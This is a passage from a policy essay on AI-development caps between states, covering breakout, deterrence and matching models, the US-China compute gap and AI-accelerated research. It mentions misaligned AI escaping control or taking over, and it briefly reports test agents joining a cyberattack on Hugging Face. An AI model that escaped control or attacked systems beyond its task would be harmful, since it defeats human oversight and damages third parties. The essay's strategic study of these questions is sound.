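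When ordinary AI knowledge brings little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race even without a deal, which Stafford and Trager call the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. When the benefits are larger, the laggard would do research however far behind it was, and a deal may need a gap that is neither too small nor too large, which they call the "Goldilocks" effect. In one example, the harm from losing is four times the benefit of winning, and the deal works only if the gap is exactly two steps. A laggard one step behind would rather race because it has a good chance of winning, and a leader three or more steps ahead would rather stop sharing because it has little to fear.

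If the harm from losing falls to a quarter of that, no gap between the leader and the laggard allows a deal. The laggard would accept one at any gap, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to make the concessions a deal requires. Higher stakes therefore make this bargain easier to reach, whereas in Gan's model a greater value of control makes a cap harder to keep.

Stafford and Trager also compare sharing technology with paying cash. If the leader pays cash, the gap keeps growing until the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the money from the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has to keep its word, although in some other cases only cash works.

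Some of these deals hold even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research. For some parameter values in the model, the laggard would lose more by researching secretly than it would gain from its small chance of winning. Stafford and Trager add that being able to cheat a little might persuade some laggards to join.

The leader in this model goes on to build transformative AI, so the deal is closer to a rival accepting a single developer than to a mutual cap. Such a deal could fit a cap if the leader shared only what the cap allows. The draft's real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers offered help with civilian nuclear energy in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager count about 40 countries that could build a bomb and only nine that have. They also cite studies finding that countries receiving such help were more likely to seek weapons.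 That risk would be greater under an AI cap, because pushing a model just below the threshold over it takes much less work than getting from a power reactor to a bomb.

### The United States and China in 2026

The United States has far more compute than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts compute by owner and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That figure excludes both smuggled chips and the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by then, roughly a third of the country's total.

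The largest sites differ even more. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, a training run of 10^27 operations would take almost a year at Horinger and about 25 days at Colossus 2.

Chip supply will probably widen the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. It estimates that by then Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable memory for its chips and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, a nearly hundredfold advantage overall. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a congressional committee that Chinese chips already made up 41 percent of China's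 market in 2025. But Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and he called their capacity to make leading chips the main bottleneck.

American policy could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029.

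The two countries are much closer in capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, DW described the lag as "just a few months". DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, so other countries with enough chips could start from the same level of capability.

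China has about 14 percent as much compute as the United States, by Epoch AI's count of where chips ended up. In Gan's model, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so 14 percent of the compute gives about 37 percent of the speed. That falls between the second and third rows of the table above, where the cap lasts between two and a half and eight months. Gan doesn't apply the model to these figures, and a national total is a poor guide to how many chips one project could use. An eight-month lag would also give the leader more time than the six months in the table. Still, on this measure China is a much stronger rival than the follower in Gan's main example, whose own research matches what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute could do.

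China would find it harder to match an American breakout than the United States would to match a Chinese one. Chan argues that efficient methods, smuggled chips, computers abroad and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) keep China's lag in capability small. A secret American model would have no public outputs to learn from, and the United States could cut off the computers abroad. China would then have to rely largely on its own chips and research.

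Restrictions on chips and algorithms therefore give the leader longer to answer a breakout by the follower, but they would also slow the follower's answer to a breakout by the leader. In Gan's simulations, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the rate at which it copies lengthens it to 14.9. The simulations don't measure how much the follower's answer would slow.

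The stakes may be unequal too. Chan says Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI throughout the economy and aren't aiming for AGI. If so, China has less reason to break out, but its threat to match an American breakout is also less convincing.

### More than two parties

Suppose each party to a cap has an independent 2 percent chance of breaking out in any year. This rate is an assumption, as no study supplies one. A cap between two parties then has a 0.98^20, or 67 percent, chance of lasting ten years. With five parties the chance is 0.98^50, or 36 percent. For a five-party cap to be as durable as the two-party one, each party's yearly chance of breaking out would have to fall to about 0.8 percent.

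Deterrence would lower the rate of breakout. If it halved each party's chance to 1 percent a year, the two-party cap would have an 82 percent chance of lasting ten years, and the five-party cap about 60 percent. A breakout also needn't end the cap, since the violator may stop when it sees others restart. But the chances wouldn't be independent, because one party's breakout, or even a rumour of it, gives all the others a reason to start.

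Adding parties also adds rivals who could respond. A violator loses its monopoly as soon as one of them catches up. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of a timely response deters a breakout, and four rivals could together reach that level if each had an independent chance of just over 9 percent. But one country's response doesn't necessarily protect the rest. If China matched an American breakout, European governments would face two countries above the threshold instead of one.

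Each rival may also wait for another to act, since matching is expensive and adds to the danger of a race. Suppose every rival benefits equally if anyone matches the violator, and whoever matches bears a burden half as large as that benefit. A single rival would always match. If two rivals decide without knowing each other's choice, each matches half the time, and there is a 25 percent chance that neither does. With four rivals, the chance that nobody matches rises to 40 percent. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. A 60 percent chance that someone matches would still be enough in Gan's example, but several rivals might also restart at once and make the race more dangerous than necessary.

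The parties could avoid both problems by agreeing in advance who will match a violator, with the others contributing chips or money. But they would have to trust the chosen country with a system above the threshold, and few countries have enough compute to do this. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will have about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, Europe 5 percent and other countries outside the United States 11 percent. That leaves about 69 percent for the United States, which could match any other party without help.

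If the United States violated the cap, all the others together would have less than half its compute. Under Gan's assumption about how compute affects research, they could work at about two thirds of the American speed if they pooled all their compute, while China alone would work at less than half. Pooling would be difficult because the chips would be in dozens of countries and the members would have to agree on who controlled the resulting model.

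A cap could have many members but only a few latent ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty works roughly this way, and Stafford and Trager treat it as a bargain between two groups, even though nearly every country belongs to it. Under an AI cap, most members would give up large training clusters in return for access to permitted AI. Some could still influence a violator. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all the computing power behind today's leading models comes through one chip foundry in Taiwan. Even without an AI programme of its own, Taiwan could therefore stop a violator from getting many new chips, although the violator would keep those it already had.

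## Dispute over the head start: what it is worth and whether a rival would match it

A rival with enough compute to match a breakout might still fail to deter one. The violator may have a long enough head start to disable the rival before the rival crosses the threshold. The rival may also decide not to match, because two uncontrolled AI projects would endanger it more than one would.

### Attack and defence

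States often can't protect themselves without threatening their neighbours. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that how dangerous this is depends partly on the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. A state then gains a lot by moving first, and fear alone may make it attack. If defence has the advantage, a state that moves second loses little, so it can wait.

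Jervis also asked whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Parties to an AI cap often couldn't, because preparing to match a breakout looks much like starting one. The cap's stability therefore depends heavily on how much a party gains by going first. An advantage for offence raises T, the value of an unanswered breakout, and lowers S, the value of waiting while a rival advances.

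With AI, the balance covers both whether the first party to break the cap can use its new AI to disable the others' governments or armed forces, and whether the others' latent capacity (their data centres, chip factories and power supply) would survive an attack. A violator might be unable to disarm a nuclear power but able to black out its data centres for months. That power would then stay independent but couldn't match the breakout.

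### How fast a lead grows

People who think a few months could be decisive expect AI to take over AI research. In Gan's model of this process, research with the same compute becomes ten times as fast over the 18 months between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. By Gan's formulas, the first three months at full speed account for about 4 percent of the progress between those two points, and the last three account for about half. A three-month head start is therefore worth far more near the end, which is where Plan A would pause.

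Some evidence suggests that the acceleration has begun. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of it.

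Faster research makes a head start more valuable because detection and political decisions don't speed up with it. If the pace of research doubles, a three-month head start is worth six months of progress at the old pace. METR's estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, which would make the same head start worth between 3.3 and 8.7 months.

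Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already met its own definition of dramatic acceleration. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

That extrapolation goes well beyond the evidence. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

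Figures from another developer also show fast but uneven progress. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

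Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that part of the rise may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the researchers in charge of initial training credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant. AI was therefore speeding up research a good deal by late 2026, but people still directed it.

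### What holds a leader back

A leader's AI can speed up its research but does not give it more chips. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that researchers find the easiest ideas first and that every later experiment draws on the same limited compute. For overall progress to double, research work must therefore have sped up far more than twofold. Linch sees this as evidence of how powerful AI assistance already is, but the same limits could slow a violator that had crossed the threshold.

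In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any single advance would bring a decisive lead. If AI improves through many small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. They cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI won't quickly produce military dominance. On this view, military strength still depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics may advance too slowly for a country to build them during a short head start.

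A rival could also erase much of a head start by stealing a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 keeps out a determined great power. But Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might lack the compute to compete even if it had the same models as the United States.

Nuclear weapons would be much harder to overcome. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable them all before the other side noticed. Governments can keep command systems off outside networks, and an attack with swarms of tiny drones would probably miss some launchers. If an attack disabled 95 percent of an arsenal of 600 warheads, 30 would remain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that retaliation would also be more likely than in an ordinary crisis, because a government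 might accept the risk of nuclear war to avoid losing its sovereignty.

Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), expects the leader's military advantage to be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if AI broke into nuclear command systems, a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its forces.

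Slow construction hurts the defender as well as the attacker. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the first Columbia-class missile submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. If AI made it possible to track such submarines, their owner couldn't replace them within a few months, but it could disperse them or put bombers on alert. The attacker would also have to find every submarine at once.

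There is evidence that AI can aid both cyberattack and defence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American military research agency DARPA, the competing systems found 54 planted software flaws and patched 43 of them. Neither case involved a government's most protected systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even wars between states with strong cyber forces have seen few very damaging cyberattacks.

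A three-month head start therefore seems unlikely to let a violator disarm a large nuclear power, unless progress past the threshold is extremely fast. It could be decisive against a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. Governments' beliefs about the balance of power may matter as much as the balance itself. Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. A government that expects this has a strong reason to match its rival, or to act before the rival crosses the threshold.

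### Whether latent capacity survives

Data centres are much easier to destroy than submarines. Delaney calls compute very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. An attacker could also plant malicious code in a training run, or merely claim to have done so, leaving the victim unsure whether to trust its own model. In the extreme case, a high-altitude nuclear explosion might damage enough power grids and chips to set AI development back by years.

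In the earlier example of two equal parties with six-month breakout times, the violator crosses when its rival has three months of work left. Suppose the violator immediately attacks the rival's data centres. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, destroying half the rival's compute lengthens the head start from three months to 4.2. Destroying three quarters lengthens it to six months, and destroying nine tenths lengthens it to 9.5. A large training run would be delayed more, because it takes about ten times as long on a tenth of the chips.

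Inspections also do less good if the rival's programme might not survive an attack. Gan's example requires at least a 32 percent chance that the rival answers a breakout in time. If a surviving programme would have a 50 percent chance of detecting the breakout and restarting in time, it needs at least a 64 percent chance of surviving. Chip factories matter less over a few months, because the rival can train on chips it already has. But if it loses both the chips and the factories, it may need years to recover. For matching to work, latent capacity has to be harder to destroy than it is today, or the threat of retaliation has to protect it.

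### When a rival would restart

Suppose the rival detects the breakout in time and its data centres are intact. It now has to choose between joining the race and standing by. Gan derives the condition for restarting from the same values as before:

- Y, the value of survival (1)
- χZ, the country's half of control (2)
- p₁ and p₂, the chance of catastrophe if one country or both advance (20 and 40 percent)
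- c and d, the costs of advancing and of holding back (0.8 and 0.2)

Racing is worth (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c, and standing by is worth (1 − p₁)Y − d. Subtracting one from the other shows that the rival restarts when

(1 − p₂) × χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

The left side is the share of control that the rival recovers, multiplied by the chance of surviving to use it. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the extra danger to everything else the country values. With Gan's numbers, the left side is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2, or 0.8. The left side is larger, so restarting is worthwhile and the threat is credible. If the danger from one country advancing alone stayed at 20 percent, the threat would remain credible until the danger from a race reached about 53 percent.

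Gan also tries a harsher case, using the risks from his simulation of AI development. A 36-month pause carries a 2.3 percent chance of catastrophe, and a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance. The left side of the condition falls to 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 cost of development alone. The leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring can deter one.

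Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive, so the threat to match becomes credible after 6.1 months. Growing compute then shortens the response window until, after month 10.4, deterrence needs more monitoring than the countries will pay for. The threat can therefore sustain the agreement for little more than four of the 36 months, and something else would have to ensure compliance for the first six.

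Shared fear might deter a breakout. With the same payoffs, a country in the harsher case would be tempted to break out only if it put the risk of advancing alone below about 29 percent. A government that thought its own project nearly as dangerous as a race would not want to break out.

In a less dangerous case, where full-speed development by one country carries a 25 percent risk, Gan puts the risk from a race at 28 percent. The threat to restart is then credible from the first day, but the cap prevents less harm, so the countries are willing to pay less for monitoring. The agreement holds only until month 0.1 at the original cost of monitoring, and until month 5.3 at half that cost.

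### The suicide region

A rival that would rather wait than race assumes that waiting makes it safer. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AGI, and whoever does so first takes the whole prize. Let V be the prize, I the cost of development, π the chance that the AGI stays under control, and D the harm that each player suffers if it doesn't. The payoffs are then:

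deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second = −(1 − π)D

The expected harm appears in both lines and cancels out, so a player prefers to go first whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But deployment is worth its risks only when V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π. In the range between these two values, which Tan calls the suicide region, each player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

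Suppose I is 1, D is 10 and there is an even chance that the AGI stays under control. A player would deploy for any prize above 2, but only a prize above 12 would justify the risk. If D rises to 100, the second threshold rises to 102 and the first stays at 2, so a worse catastrophe widens the region between them without making anyone more cautious. A lower chance of control does raise the first threshold, because a player has to survive to enjoy the prize.

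Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, since its ability to retaliate also restrains the enemy. A first strike becomes less attractive as the harm from failure grows. In Tan's model, the loser of an AGI race can't retaliate because the winner dominates it completely, and a state that holds back is still exposed to the winner's mistakes.

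Confidence in one's own safety work makes this worse. If a player thinks its AGI would stay under control 60 percent of the time and its rival's only 50 percent, going first prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × D, where D is the loss if control fails. With D at 10, that equals the cost of development, so the player would deploy even for no prize. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and because it grows with D, the players who fear catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry.

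The model applies less to a working cap than to what follows a breakout. It compares going first with coming second, so it assumes that someone will deploy. If both parties hold back under a cap, neither suffers D, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose before a race begins, and restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. A breakout could move the parties from the situation in that model to the one in Tan's.

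At that point, Tan's argument makes the threat to match more believable. If the violator's project is as dangerous alone as a race would be, p₁ equals p₂ and the last term in Gan's condition disappears. With Gan's other values, restarting is then worthwhile as long as the risk is below 70 percent. But in Tan's model, matching is worthless once the violator has deployed, because the winner takes everything. The rival has to deploy first, perhaps with an unsafe system. Tan therefore expects verification to calm the parties while AGI is distant and to set off a sprint when one of them gets close.

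One of the remedies Tan proposes is sharing the prize. If the loser receives half, going first brings no advantage, and in the example above, giving the loser about 45 percent would stop premature deployment. Sharing would be hard to enforce, because a country that dominated all the others could refuse to share. It should work better if the head start brings wealth without a decisive lead, though it is also less necessary in that case.

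### The case against racing

Tan assumes that the first AGI wins everything, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead would be decisive, as part of a broader case against racing. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only the other races.

They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because racing makes several catastrophes more likely. One is a takeover by misaligned AI. Even if alignment were solved, AI that obeys its owners could help a small group seize power or frighten a rival into preventive war. Racing also makes alignment harder. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities lose much of their value too, because a developer that can't risk stopping gains little from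 learning that its AI is dangerous.

Because they doubt that a lead would be decisive, they then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. They doubt it partly because a very fast intelligence explosion might leave nobody in control, so even the winner wouldn't dominate anyone. Racing alone is now worth no more than mutual restraint, so a country has no reason to race if its rival holds back.

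Under the earlier condition for compliance, a violator must face a 50 percent chance of a timely response with the original payoffs. This threshold falls to 33 percent if a race is more dangerous, and no deterrence is needed if racing alone is worth less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so these percentages indicate only the direction of each effect.

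Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument about danger can also weaken a cap. They take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race. Their payoffs favour racing, by 1 to 0, but they admit that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If it is, joining the race could be worse than standing by, and the threat to match would fail. Their doubts about a decisive lead don't have this drawback, since they reduce both the temptation to cheat and the other party's fear of cheating. They also argue that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, because the rival has less reason to fear domination.

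### If nobody can control the result

Scher and colleagues reject matching for a more basic reason. They argue that developers cannot directly set the goals of the AI they train, so a superintelligence built with today's methods would probably escape anyone's control. A rival that matched the violator would only add a second uncontrolled system.

In Gan's simulations, the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's project. In a full-speed race, the risk is 80 percent if it can and 99 percent if both projects run to completion. With a 24-month mutual pause followed by renewed development, the risks are 7 and 79 percent respectively. Catching up is therefore a poor response to a rival's head start if each new system brings its own chance of disaster.

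The objection is strongest when the threshold is superintelligence. If the cap stops AI at a lower level, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, a rival could match the violator and still be far from uncontrollable AI. But both could then race on to a level that nobody can control.

The value of the threat depends on what governments believe about alignment. The table scales all three of Gan's risks together so that, as in his main example, one country advancing alone carries half the risk of a race, and mutual restraint carries a quarter.

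| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Rival's gain from matching | Violator's gain over the cap if unanswered | Chance of a timely answer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.15 | 1.23 | 60% |
| 20% | 0.90 | 1.05 | 50% |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 32% |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.53 | 23% |
| 60% | −0.10 | 0.35 | no credible threat |
| 90% | −0.85 | −0.18 | none needed |

Below about 56 percent, the rival would match a breakout, and greater danger makes the violator easier to deter. Between 56 and 80 percent, breaking out is still tempting, but the rival would rather not match it. Above 80 percent, nobody wants to break out. The exact limits depend on Gan's illustrative payoffs, but a middle range like this appears whenever matching stops being worthwhile before breaking out does.

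Deterrence weakens further when governments disagree about the risk of a race. Suppose one government puts that risk at 20 percent and its rival puts it at 60 percent. The first government expects to gain 1.05 from a breakout if its rival doesn't respond, and if it knows its rival's estimate, it expects no response. A company that claims to have solved alignment could therefore undermine deterrence by convincing only its own government.

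Joint safety tests might bring the two governments' estimates of the risk closer together. If the tests convinced the rival that the risk was nearer 20 percent, its threat to match would become credible. But if better safety methods lowered both governments' estimates from 50 percent to 20 percent, a breakout would become more tempting, and deterring it would require a 50 percent chance of a timely response, up from 23 percent.
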